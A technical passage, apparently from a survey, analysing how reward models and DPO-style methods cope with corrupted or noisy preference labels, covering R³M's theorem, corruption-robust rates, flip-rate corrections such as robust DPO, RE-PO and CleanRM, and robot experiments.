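An adversary who can choose which labels to corrupt does more damage by concentrating on one topic. Suppose that 1% of the labels concern one topic and the adversary replaces all of them with coin flips. The data then contain no information about the gaps on that topic, so every method gets them wrong in some cases, and the average squared error over the dataset is about 1% of the squared gap on that topic. The same argument applies to any number s of corrupted labels out of n, so no method can avoid an error of order s/n when the adversary can choose which labels to corrupt. The theorem's corruption term therefore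 has the right form.

### The theorem's estimator makes no corrections

The theorem's choice of λ undercuts its claim about R³M. The objective for the whole dataset is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma(g_i+\delta_i)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|$$

For a positive $\delta_i$, its slope in $\delta_i$ is

$$\lambda-\frac1n\big(1-\sigma(g_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

With λ = 1/n, this equals $\sigma(g_i+\delta_i)/n$, which is always positive. Raising any δ above zero therefore increases the objective, and a negative δ is never best, so the minimum is at δ = 0 for every label, whatever the rewards are.

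This derivation uses only the paper's formulas, and it agrees with the closed-form update for R³M. The theorem's λ, expressed per label, is 1, and at that value R³M applies no correction to any label. The theorem therefore describes ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded rewards. It shows that a small number of errors does limited harm to standard training, but it offers no evidence that R³M does better.

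By the same algebra, the theorem's estimator sets every fitted δ to zero and flags no labels, so the theorem does not support the claim by Bukharin and colleagues that their approach can "identify potential outliers". The estimator's average squared error in the perturbation factors is at most sC²/n, which is small only because few labels are perturbed.

A smaller λ doesn't easily fix the argument. The proof requires λ to be at least the steepest slope of the log-likelihood in any single δ, measured at the fitted rewards and the true perturbations. If B is 1, gaps lie between −1.41 and 1.41, and an uncorrupted label can have a slope as high as 0.80 in per-label terms. Setting λ to 0.80 covers that case, but R³M then corrects only labels with gaps below −1.41, which no label can have. Any λ that is safe for every possible dataset therefore again leaves R³M correcting no labels.

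For larger rewards, no such guarantee can hold at the values of λ that Bukharin and colleagues used for language models. For example, when the true reward gap between a pair is 3 and λ is 0.75, R³M converges to a gap of 3.25 even with unlimited clean labels.

The probability model in the analysis also has a defect. It adds the same δ to the gap whichever response the annotator chooses. With a gap of 0.2 and a δ of −3, the two possible labels have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, which don't sum to 1. Adding δ when one response wins and subtracting it when the other wins fixes this, but every fitted δ is still zero at λ = 1/n.

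### How large the bound is

The constants matter as well as the rate. With B = C = 1, γ is about 0.075 and the coefficient of s/n, which is 16/γ², is about 2,800. If 1% of labels are corrupted, the corruption term alone is about 28. But when B = 1, two gaps can differ by at most 2.83, so the average squared error in the gaps cannot exceed 8. The bound is below 8 only if fewer than about 0.28% of labels are corrupted. Ignoring the data and giving every response a reward of zero would produce an average squared error of at most 2, and the bound falls below 2 only if fewer than about 0.07% of labels are corrupted.

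Even these figures are for mild corruption. A perturbation of size 1 on the clearest possible pair lowers the chance of a correct label from 80% to 60%, so the better response still usually wins. For the worse response to win 99% of the time, C must be about 6. The coefficient then rises to about 44 million, and the bound is informative only if fewer than one label in five million is corrupted.

Representing a malicious annotator who always picks the worse response would require an infinite perturbation, which the assumptions exclude. They also exclude the "irrational" noise in Bukharin and colleagues' own experiments, which reverses the clearest labels with certainty. Proofs of this kind often have loose constants, so the numbers don't predict how well R³M or ordinary training performs. But with these numbers, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a dataset in which 1% of labels are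 wrong.

### Rates when the corrupted share is fixed

Several theorems allow a fixed share ε of the data to be corrupted, and their guarantees leave some error. Most of them measure this error by the suboptimality gap, which is how much less true reward the trained policy gets than a better one. A policy is a rule for choosing responses, such as a language model. These theorems assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and their rates depend on how well the data covers those features.

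Under uniform coverage, the training pairs differ in every direction of the feature space, so they provide information about every weight. The number ξ measures how much the pairs vary in the least-covered direction. Weaker conditions require coverage only of the directions that matter for one target policy.

The trimmed-likelihood approach of Mandal and colleagues allows for altered features as well as altered labels. The suboptimality gap is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$ under uniform coverage, grows like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ under a weaker condition, and grows like $\sqrt\varepsilon$ under a different one.

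"Nearly proportional" leaves out a factor that matters at realistic error rates. The exact dependence is $\varepsilon\,e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$, which is 0.086 at ε = 1% and 0.28 at ε = 5%, while $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.10 and 0.22. Ignoring other factors, the nearly linear rate beats the square-root rate only when less than about 1.8% of the data is corrupted.

The corruption term also dominates only when there is a great deal of data. For the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ rate, the required number of labels grows like $d^5/\varepsilon^3$ when each task is a single response. With $d = 100$ features and $\varepsilon = 1\%$ corruption, that is roughly $10^{16}$ labels.

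Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study an adversary who sees all the data but can change only labels. Their estimator also handles labels that people have randomized for privacy. Without that randomization, it is ordinary maximum likelihood. They show that, in the training-weighted measure that Bukharin and colleagues use, its error is at most of order

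$$\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{\gamma}+\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

apart from terms for the confidence level and regularization. Here γ depends only on the bound on the rewards. Squaring this expression gives the two terms of the R³M theorem, with ε for s/n and d for |S||A|. Ordinary maximum likelihood thus has a guarantee of the same order against an adversary who may reverse labels with certainty, and the constant C isn't needed.

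Under uniform coverage, Zhou and colleagues bound the distance between the fitted and true weights by a term proportional to ε/(γξ), plus a sampling term that vanishes. Earlier work on trimmed likelihood had an extra factor of log(1/ε). Their proof shows that the simpler method suffices because the gradient of each label's loss with respect to its own gap is at most 1 in size and the features are bounded, so changing a fraction ε of the labels can shift the average gradient by at most ε. Corrupted features have no such limit, so trimming and filtering have a clearer purpose there.

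Zhou and colleagues also found an error in an earlier proof by Mandal and colleagues. One step replaced a sum of two exponentials with its minimum value, but a minus sign in front reversed the direction of the inequality. The correct step adds a factor of 1/γ to the stated bound. A version of Mandal and colleagues' paper dated July 2026 includes a corresponding factor of $e^{2L}$, where L bounds the size of the features. The bound depends on ε as before, but it now grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. In Zhou and colleagues' result, 1/γ is about 5 when gaps are at most 1, about 22 when they are at most 3, and about 150 when they are at most 5.

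Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the analysis to several agents, each with its own preference on every pair. They measure error by the Nash gap, the total that the agents could gain if each changed its own behavior while the others kept theirs. This gap is nearly proportional to ε under uniform coverage and proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when the data covers only an equilibrium and single-agent departures from it. The algorithms for both cases are computationally intractable, but a much faster algorithm achieves the square-root rate for a looser kind of equilibrium.

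| Result | What the adversary may change | Uniform coverage | Weaker coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and features | Nearly ε | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ or $\sqrt\varepsilon$, depending on the condition |
| Zhou and colleagues | Labels | ε | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ |
| Nika and colleagues | Labels and features, several agents | Nearly ε | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ |

These exponents also determine how much cleaning the labels helps. Cutting the corrupted share from 2% to 1% halves a bound proportional to ε, but lowers a square-root bound by 29% and a fourth-root bound by 16%.

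The linear rate is less useful when there are many features. With features scaled to length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, so the bound ε/(γξ) is at least dε/γ. Under a weaker coverage assumption, Zhou and colleagues bound the suboptimality gap by a term of order $\sqrt{d\kappa\varepsilon}/\gamma$, where κ measures how poorly the data covers the target policy. The linear bound is smaller only if ε is below κ/d. With 1,000 features and κ = 1, fewer than 0.1% of labels would have to be corrupted.

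The weaker-coverage result requires a cautious policy. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible rewards, rather than a single fitted one, and picks the policy with the best worst case over that set. The size of the set depends on ε, the corrupted share, so someone has to supply a value for it even though fitting the reward doesn't require one. DPO has no such step. Zhou and colleagues also prove a square-root rate for DPO, but only if the data covers every policy that the model could represent.

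Correcting for random label flips can make an estimator more vulnerable to adversarial changes. If labels flip at random with a known probability q, an estimator can correct for the flips by multiplying each label's influence by 1/(1 − 2q). When an adversary changes labels after the random flips, this correction magnifies the adversary's changes too. With q at 27%, Zhou and colleagues' bound on the damage grows by a factor of about 2.2. If the adversary acts before the flips, the bound doesn't include this extra factor.

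### Lower bounds and the limits of linear theory

Fewer lower bounds are known than upper bounds. Zhou and colleagues use a 2022 result by Zhang and colleagues on learning from numerical rewards, which shows that in the worst case every method has a suboptimality gap of at least a constant times dε. Corrupting only the rewards is enough to produce this worst case. Learning from preferences is at least as hard as learning from numerical rewards, so the bound also applies there. Under uniform coverage, in the best case of ξ = 1/d, this lower bound matches Zhou and colleagues' upper bound except for the factor 1/γ. They conjecture that the dependence on ξ is also optimal.

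With weaker coverage, the upper bound grows like $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the lower bound like ε, and the true rate is unknown. Both rates can arise when an adversary erases one topic. The root-mean-square error in the reward gaps is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, because the gaps may be completely wrong on a fraction ε of the data. But if the topic is equally rare in users' prompts, the policy makes bad choices on only a fraction ε of them. Poor coverage could make the loss larger, for instance if the topic is much more common in users' prompts than in the training data.

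All these rates assume a linear reward. Nika and colleagues explain that extending them to nonlinear rewards would require robust maximum-likelihood methods beyond generalized linear models, and they know of none. The bounds can therefore apply to a reward model with fixed features, where only the last layer is trained. They no longer apply when training changes the whole network, because a wrong label can then also alter the features.

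### Guarantees for detecting wrong comparisons

Work on ranking offers guarantees for finding outliers, but under conditions that preference data rarely meets. For Huber-LASSO, the ranking method with one outlier term per comparison, Xu and colleagues prove that detection is reliable when the outliers are strong enough and the comparisons form an Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which every pair of items has the same chance of being compared. For 1,000 items, comparing roughly 7,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs is enough to link all the items together.

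Language-model data can fail both conditions. "Strong enough" means that an outlier is much larger than ordinary noise, but on an ambiguous pair either label is plausible, so a wrong one doesn't stand out. And if each prompt has two new responses, the comparison graph consists of isolated pairs. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the errors that would be hardest to detect by other means.

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) uses a matrix of the probabilities that each of n responses beats each of the others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of each probability is the difference between two responses' scores, so the matrix of log-odds has rank 2 and its entries are highly redundant. Corruption adds a second matrix that is mostly zeros. Robust principal component analysis can separate the two matrices, and the responses can then be ranked from the corrected one.

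Nguyen and colleagues describe their method as tolerating O(n) corrupted comparisons per response, where n is the number of responses. This assumes fewer than n/(512μ²r) corrupted comparisons per response, where r is the matrix's rank and μ measures how unevenly its structure is spread over the responses. With r = 2 and μ at its minimum of 1, fewer than one comparison in 1,024 can be corrupted. With 1,024 or fewer responses, the assumption allows no corrupted comparisons.

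Accurate recovery is possible even though this limit allows a fixed share of entries to be wrong, because it caps the errors in every row of the matrix. That is a much stronger assumption than a cap on errors overall. An adversary who shifts every pair from 50–50 to 55–45 breaks the limit by corrupting every entry, and one who overwrites all the comparisons for one response breaks it by corrupting a whole row. The errors that the limit does allow are thinly scattered, and each is surrounded by hundreds of correct entries that are inconsistent with it.

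Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, limit the share of malicious voters instead of the share of corrupted comparisons. They assume that honest voters follow the Bradley–Terry model, while malicious voters know the true scores and the honest votes and can coordinate. A standard ranking algorithm fails even when a small fixed share of the voters is malicious. Their algorithm gives a reliable ranking whenever honest voters outnumber malicious ones. They also prove that no algorithm can reliably produce a satisfactory ranking once malicious voters are in the majority.

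### When a bounded share is a natural premise

These theorems fit best when a minority of annotators is malicious. Bukharin and colleagues consider this more worrying than a lack of training, and give the example of annotators who deliberately mark hateful or harmful content as desirable when labeling data for a moderation system. A developer who knows how much work each annotator did, and believes that most of them are honest, can put an upper limit on the share of labels that malicious annotators control. Worst-case analysis is also appropriate, because a malicious annotator may choose labels to cause harm.

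Whether corruption stays sparse as a dataset grows depends on whether the number of malicious annotators grows too. One saboteur who contributes 500 bad labels and then leaves accounts for 5% of a dataset of 10,000 labels but only 0.05% of a million. If 2 of 40 annotators with equal workloads are malicious, they control 5% of the labels. If the developer instead hires 400 people from the same pool, about 20 will be malicious, and their share will still be about 5%. Sparse corruption describes an attacker who can corrupt only a fixed number of labels, while constant-fraction contamination describes a pool with a stable proportion of malicious annotators. Both assumptions fail if one person can open many accounts.

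Honest mistakes have no comparable limit, because everyone makes them and vetting people for malice doesn't prevent them. Mandal and colleagues nonetheless use the same ε for attacks and for noisy human judgment. The worst-case bounds may also be too pessimistic for honest mistakes, because tired or confused annotators aren't trying to choose the most damaging labels.

Collecting several votes per pair gives more protection on clear pairs than on ambiguous ones. Suppose that 5% of annotators are malicious and always vote for the same response, and that three randomly chosen people label each pair. If honest annotators all agree on the other response, the malicious annotators win only when at least two of them label the same pair, which happens about 0.7% of the time. If honest annotators are evenly split, one malicious annotator can break a tie between the other two. Malicious annotators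 then decide about 7.5% of outcomes, compared with 5% when each pair has a single label.

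## What can be recovered when label noise is not sparse

In the worst-case theorems, some error remains however much data is collected, because nobody can tell which labels an adversary changed. Honest mistakes often follow a pattern, and if the pattern is known, a method can correct for it even when a third of the labels are wrong. A much smaller share of wrong labels can cause lasting error if they all fall on one kind of pair and are wrong in the same direction.

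### Flip rates below and above one half

Let p be the probability that an uncorrupted label favors the better of two responses, and let ρ be the probability that the label then flips. The recorded label favors the better response with probability

$$q=(1-\rho)\,p+\rho\,(1-p)=\tfrac12+(1-2\rho)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Flips therefore shrink the distance from an even split by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 0.4 and q is 0.54. The better response keeps its majority, but the margin is smaller. The same holds for any flip rate below one half, even if the rate differs for every pair. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a general version for classifiers, showing that under instance-dependent noise, a method that learns to predict the noisy labels as well as possible also predicts the clean ones.

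When ρ passes one half, the factor turns negative and most labels favor the worse response. If p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, q is 0.26, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong answer look more certain. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, uniform flip noise at 30% corrupts about 30,000 but leaves the better response ahead on every kind of pair. A fault that flips 80% of the labels on 5,000 pairs of one kind corrupts only 4,000, but it trains the reward model to prefer the worse response on all pairs of that kind.

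A bias that annotators share can reverse a majority by changing far fewer labels than symmetric noise would have to, because it changes them all in the same direction. Suppose that one time in five, annotators ignore the content and pick the longer response. On pairs where the longer response is worse, they choose the better one with probability 0.8p, where p is the probability without the bias. If p is 0.95, this falls to 0.76, and most labels still favor the better response. If p is 0.6, it falls to 0.48, and most labels favor the worse one. The bias changes only 12% of the labels on those close pairs, but symmetric noise would have to flip 60% of them to have the same effect.

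A correct majority on every pair doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose response A is better than B by a reward gap of 1, and B is better than C by 1. If 40% of labels flip on the two pairs that include A and none flip on the third, A beats B 54.6% of the time, A beats C 57.6% of the time and B beats C 73.1% of the time. The majority is right on all three pairs. But when the pairs have equally many labels, ordinary maximum likelihood ranks responses by their total wins. With 100 comparisons on each pair, B has about 119 wins and A has about 112, so the reward model would put B first.

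The ranking in this example fails because A against C, the clearest comparison, has a high flip rate. If the flip rate depends only on the reward gap, stays below one half and falls as the gap widens, a larger true gap always produces a larger observed majority, and ranking by wins gives the correct order. Noise concentrated on ambiguous pairs therefore does little harm to the order of the rewards if it has no consistent direction, though it still distorts their size.

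### Correcting for a known flip rate

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, showed how to correct a classifier's loss when the probability of each kind of label error is known. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the idea to preference labels with uniform flip noise. Write ℓ(g) for the usual loss, −log σ(g), at a reward gap g. Their corrected loss is

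$$\hat\ell(g)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(g)-\rho\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.3, this is 1.75 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label. To see why it works, take a label whose gap was g before any flip. With probability 1 − ρ it stays as it was, and with probability ρ the two losses trade places. In the average, the ℓ(−g) terms cancel, and what remains is

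$$\frac{(1-\rho)^2-\rho^2}{1-2\rho}\,\ell(g)=\ell(g)$$

So the noisy data give, on average, the same loss as clean data would. The correction doesn't identify any wrong labels. Since ℓ(−g) − ℓ(g) = g, the corrected loss is the ordinary loss minus ρg/(1 − 2ρ), which adds the same constant to every label's pull. With ρ = 0.3, a label at a gap of −3 has a pull of 1.70, compared with 0.95 under ordinary training and 0.30 under R³M with λ = 0.3. Wrong labels pull harder than under ordinary training, but so do the correct labels, which outnumber them, and the net extra pull offsets the shrinkage.

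This is why the method tolerates dense noise. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for policies that are linear in fixed features and with good coverage, the error is of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\rho}\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

with d features and n labels. It goes to zero as n grows, unlike the error from a fixed share of adversarial labels. The price of uniform flips is a larger dataset, by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². That is about 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%. For neural networks whose features change during training, the bound has an extra term that more data does not shrink.

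All of this requires the right value of ρ. If the assumed rate is $\hat\rho$ and a pair has many labels, the fitted probability is

$$\tfrac12+\frac{1-2\rho}{1-2\hat\rho}\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

For a true flip rate of 30%, the results are:

| True p | Observed q | Fitted, assuming 10% | Fitted, assuming 30% | Fitted, assuming 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.80 | No finite gap |
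| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 | No finite gap |

Guessing too low a rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while guessing too high exaggerates every preference and here sends the gap to infinity on any pair with a true p above 0.75. Even with the right rate, the loss on a pair with only one label has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap grows. The theorem avoids this by limiting the size of the parameters.

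Label smoothing, a common remedy for noisy preferences, adds ρ times the opposite label's loss, whereas the corrected loss subtracts it. Smoothing keeps reward gaps from growing too large, but it also further shrinks gaps that label noise has already shrunk. With q = 0.54 and ρ = 0.3, the fitted probability is 0.516.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues don't know the error rate, so they tune it. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% gave the highest accuracy on held-out labels. Those labels are noisy too, but uniform flips shrink every model's accuracy toward one half by the same factor, so the comparison between settings is still fair. The rate chosen this way is a poor estimate of the true error rate, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and a wrong rate mainly changes the size of the gap between the scores.

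The correction also works only on average. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) shows that loss correction usually helps on examples that appear many times in the training data but fails with substantial probability on rare ones. In most preference datasets every pair appears only once, so the averaging has to happen across similar pairs, and a large model that memorizes single pairs can memorize their errors too.

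### One observed probability, two unknowns

A single rate for the whole dataset leaves a trace in the labels. Under uniform flips, q can never exceed 1 − ρ, so if annotators choose the same way 95% of the time on the clearest pairs, the rate is at most 5%. This check fails when each pair can have its own rate. The labels on a pair can reveal at most q, and q depends on both p and ρ. Suppose that 54% of the labels on some pair favor response A. All of the following explain it equally well:

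| Chance of preferring A before flips | Flip rate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0% | A near-tie, labeled without error |
| 0.60 | 30% | A mild preference with frequent errors |
| 0.90 | 45% | A strong preference, labeled almost at random |
| 0.40 | 70% | A preference for the other response, mostly reversed |

A mild preference with a 30% flip rate and a strong preference with a 45% flip rate predict the same labels, although the frequent errors fall on a fairly close pair in the first case and on a clear one in the second. The labels alone therefore can't show whether errors are concentrated on ambiguous pairs. Comparisons that share responses can rule out some explanations, because the reward gaps have to add up, but a dataset with two new responses for each prompt has no such comparisons. With one label per pair, even q is unknown.

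Repeated labels help if each example is assumed to have a hidden true label. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labeled data, reproduces a proof by Liu and colleagues that identifying instance-dependent error rates takes at least three independent noisy labels per example. The true label has two possible values, each with its own error rate, so there are three unknowns, the two rates and the probability that the true label is positive. Two labels from the same process provide only two independent facts, how often one label is positive and how often both are, and a third label provides the missing one.

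The proof requires all three labels to be noisy copies of the same hidden label. Under the Bradley–Terry model with flips, each annotator instead forms a separate preference before any error occurs. The labels on a pair are then independent draws with probability q, and any number of them can only be used to estimate q. More votes from the same kind of annotator therefore can't separate genuine disagreement from error.

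### Where each method gets the missing information

Patrini and colleagues' second correction leaves the loss as it is and changes the predicted probability. For preferences, it gives

$$-\log\big((1-\rho)\,\sigma(g)+\rho\,\sigma(-g)\big)$$

A likelihood that includes the label flip rate ρ has the same optimum as robust DPO when ρ is correct and every pair has many labels, but it gives much less weight to a label that contradicts the model. With ρ = 0.3 and a reward gap of −3, such a label contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.06, compared with 1.70 under robust DPO. Three of the recent methods use this likelihood and differ mainly in how they obtain ρ.

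Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use one rate below one half for the whole dataset. With $a=\hat\rho/(1-\hat\rho)$, their loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{g}+a}{e^{g}+1}$$

Multiplying the fraction by $1-\hat\rho$ turns it into the probability in the previous formula, so the two losses differ only by a constant. The gradient is largest for labels that mildly contradict the reward model. At an assumed error rate of 30%, it peaks at a reward gap of −0.42.

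Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm if the true preference on every pair is certain (p = 1). They extend the result to pair-specific noise by setting one global rate at least as high as the worst pair's. This would remove the main difficulty with robust DPO, but the assumption solves the identification problem by treating all disagreement as error, which contradicts the Bradley–Terry account of close pairs. If p is 0.6 and the true flip rate is 10%, the observed majority is 58%, and assuming a rate of 40% gives a fitted probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6. If one pair has a rate of 45% and the developer uses that rate everywhere, the loss treats any majority above 55% as unanimous.

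Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, let the rate vary between annotators instead of between pairs. Each annotator k has a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability that a label from that person matches the error-free preference. If p is the current model's probability for the recorded label, the chance that the label is correct is

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k+(1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

Training alternates between computing these weights and updating the model. The loss counts each label with weight w and its opposite with weight 1 − w, and an annotator's new reliability is the average of the weights on their labels. Suppose an annotator has a reliability of 0.9. If the model gives one of their labels a probability of 0.05, the label gets a weight of 0.32, so the opposite label counts for more. If the pair is close and the model gives the label a probability of 0.45, the weight is 0.88, and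 the label barely changes the annotator's estimated reliability.

The extra information is the annotator's identity. If one person contradicts the model on clear pairs more often than colleagues who see similar pairs, the pairs can't explain the difference. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated, but they acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method trust wrong labels. They tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset that identifies 227 annotators. Their main training sets don't identify annotators, so there they treat all labels as the work of one virtual annotator, which amounts to estimating a single uniform flip rate.

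Xu and colleagues let the rate vary from pair to pair, and they reject the sparsity assumption behind R³M. Their flipping-aware loss uses the same formula with

$$\rho_i=\sigma\big(\langle\omega,h_i\rangle+\omega_0\big)$$

where the learned weights ω apply to six features $h_i$ of the pair. These are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the language model, and of their implicit rewards. After a warm-up that trains only the flip model, training alternates between the flip model and the language model. When the estimated rate is one half, the label has no influence. Above one half, the training direction reverses, so the method can in principle repair a class of pairs whose labels are mostly wrong.

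The method has no outside information, so it must separate error from preference using only the features and the logistic formula. One theorem shows that the loss recovers the clean solution if the flip rates are accurate, and another shows that the flip model converges to the right weights if the preference probabilities are accurate. Neither covers learning both together. Replacing the preference probability p with 1 − p and the flip rate ρ with 1 − ρ leaves the probability of the observed label unchanged, so the fit alone can't distinguish a 30% flip rate from a 70% rate with the opposite preference. Which one training finds has to depend on the starting model.

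SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, doesn't estimate error rates. It trains on ratings of single responses, each of which has its own probability ρ(x) of being wrong, and it relies on agreement between similar responses. It matches each rated response x, with rating r, to the reward model's prediction $\hat r'$ for some response x′, at a cost of

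$$d(x,x')+\ell(r,\hat r')$$

The first term is the distance between the two responses in a fixed embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. The second is the disagreement between the rating and the prediction. The total is high for a rating that conflicts with the predictions for similar responses. Optimal transport finds the matching with the lowest overall total, and SelectiveRM requires it to cover only a share κ of the data. The ratings with the highest totals stay unmatched and have no effect on that training step.

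The paper proves that the error on the retained ratings is at most the matching cost plus a noise term, which is their average error probability multiplied by the largest possible loss. Discarding ratings helps if it lowers that average, but the bound doesn't cover the discarded responses. The developer has to choose κ, ideally close to the share of correct ratings. The method resembles trimmed likelihood and has the same risk of discarding legitimate minority judgments. The noise can be dense as long as most ratings of similar responses are right.

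Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, state that pair- or response-specific rates are generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone, and they add clean labels. CleanRM also works on single responses, each recorded as good (1) or bad (0). It allows different error rates in the two directions: μ(x) is the chance that a truly good response is recorded as bad, and ν(x) the chance that a truly bad one is recorded as good. The probability of a good record is then

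$$P(\text{recorded good})=(1-\mu-\nu)\,P(\text{truly good})+\nu$$

A small network predicts both rates for each response, and CleanRM inverts this equation to turn a recorded label r into an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat r^*=\frac{r-\hat\nu}{1-\hat\mu-\hat\nu}$$

With μ at 0.3 and ν at 0.1, a recorded 1 becomes 1.5 and a recorded 0 becomes about −0.17. Neither is a possible label, but with these rates they average to 1 over truly good responses and to 0 over truly bad ones. CleanRM adjusts the network until the responses and their recovered labels resemble the clean set as closely as possible, again measured by optimal transport. It then trains the reward model with a corrected loss, which for a response recorded as good is

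$$\frac{(1-\hat\nu)\,\ell_1-\hat\mu\,\ell_0}{1-\hat\mu-\hat\nu}$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the losses for the labels good and bad. When the two rates are equal, this has the form of the robust DPO correction.

Pan and colleagues reserved 5% of the training data as the clean set in their experiments, and they suggest expert audits or repeated annotation as ways to get one. Their proof that the estimated rates converge to the true ones is narrow because it uses the average recorded label for truly good and truly bad responses, which nobody observes, while the algorithm has only single labels. The proof also assumes that every response has both good and bad responses among its close neighbors.

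| Method | What the error rate can vary with | What makes up for the missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | Nothing | The true flip rate |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | The pair, up to a ceiling | The ceiling, and the assumption that true preferences are certain |
| RE-PO | The annotator | Annotator identities and a well-calibrated model |
| Flipping-aware loss | Length, log-probability and implicit reward | A logistic formula for the rate and a good starting model |
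| SelectiveRM | The response | The share to keep, and mostly correct ratings on similar responses |
| CleanRM | The response and the direction of the error | A small clean set |

The annotators who pick the longer response one time in five are a hard case for most of these methods. On close pairs where the longer response is worse, 52% of labels favor it. Robust DPO and Wang and colleagues' loss would exaggerate that majority. RE-PO would tend to learn the bias toward length as a true preference and lower its reliability estimates for annotators who don't share it. The flipping-aware loss can't represent the bias, because its features ignore which response is longer. SelectiveRM would keep the biased ratings, because similar responses have similarly biased ratings. CleanRM's equation, carried over to pairs, can represent the bias with μ = 0.2 and ν = 0. Dividing the share of labels that favor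 the shorter response, 0.48, by 0.8 then recovers the original 0.6. That works only if those rates can be estimated from the clean set. If the people who labeled the clean set have the same bias, their labels will also favor the shorter response 48% of the time, and the estimated rates will be zero.

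## Experiments that add known label errors

Most real preference data has no record of which labels are correct, so researchers usually test robust methods by adding errors themselves. They start with labels they treat as correct, corrupt a known share by a chosen rule, train on the result and measure how much performance falls. In simulated robotics, a known reward function supplies the correct labels and also scores the trained policy. With language data, the starting labels come from annotators, and a stronger language model usually evaluates the outcome.

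The original labels in language data already contain an unknown number of errors, so the added error rate differs from the total error rate. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels would leave 32% wrong, because some flips would correct existing errors. Flipping 40% would leave 44% wrong.

The experimenter chooses how many labels are wrong and which ones, so these experiments can show how much of a particular kind of noise a method tolerates, but not how much noise real data contain or which pairs it affects. A method's success also doesn't show what kind of noise the data contain, because R³M assumes errors are rare but often helps when they are common.

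### R³M on simulated robots

Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. Each preference label compares two short stretches of a robot's behavior. Training alternates between improving the policy against the current reward model and refitting the reward model to newly labeled comparisons. Results are averaged over ten random seeds, and a score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward.

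The stochastic rule draws each label from the Bradley–Terry model at a temperature of 1, 2 or 3, so most errors fall on close pairs. The myopic rule imitates a labeler who overweights recent events. It compares stretches of 16 steps, and each step counts 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 times as much as the one after it. At 0.3, the last step carries about 70% of the weight.

The irrational rule starts from correct labels and reverses those on the pairs with the largest true reward gaps. In a batch of 64 it reverses 4, 8 or 16 labels, which is 6.25%, 12.5% or 25%. The scores under this rule were:

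| Robot | Training loss | 6.25% reversed | 12.5% reversed | 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Standard | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| HalfCheetah | R³M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ant | Standard | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant | R³M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | Standard | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | R³M | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

R³M had the higher average in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot, rule and noise level. The exception was HalfCheetah at 6.25%, the lowest irrational rate. This consistency is stronger evidence than most of the individual differences. On HalfCheetah at 25%, for example, scores varied so much between seeds that the gap between 0.09 and 0.21 is only about one standard error.

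The tuning also favored R³M. On HalfCheetah and Ant, Bukharin and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of training passes for the standard loss. For R³M, they tried each of those with nine values of λ, making 81 combinations. For each method, they kept the combination that gave the best-performing policy. The best of 81 noisy results tends to look better than the best of nine even when the methods are equally good. Nobody could tune this way on real preference data, where the true reward is unknown.

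### Help with noise that isn't sparse

Stochastic noise violates the sparse-outlier assumption, because the share of labels favoring the worse response doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. R³M still raised the score at a temperature of 2, from 0.67 to 0.85 on Ant and from 0.41 to 0.65 on Hopper, and at a temperature of 3, from 0.79 to 0.89 on HalfCheetah. At a temperature of 1, where the labels are ordinary Bradley–Terry draws, the noise barely lowered HalfCheetah's score, which was 0.96 with the standard loss and 0.97 with R³M.

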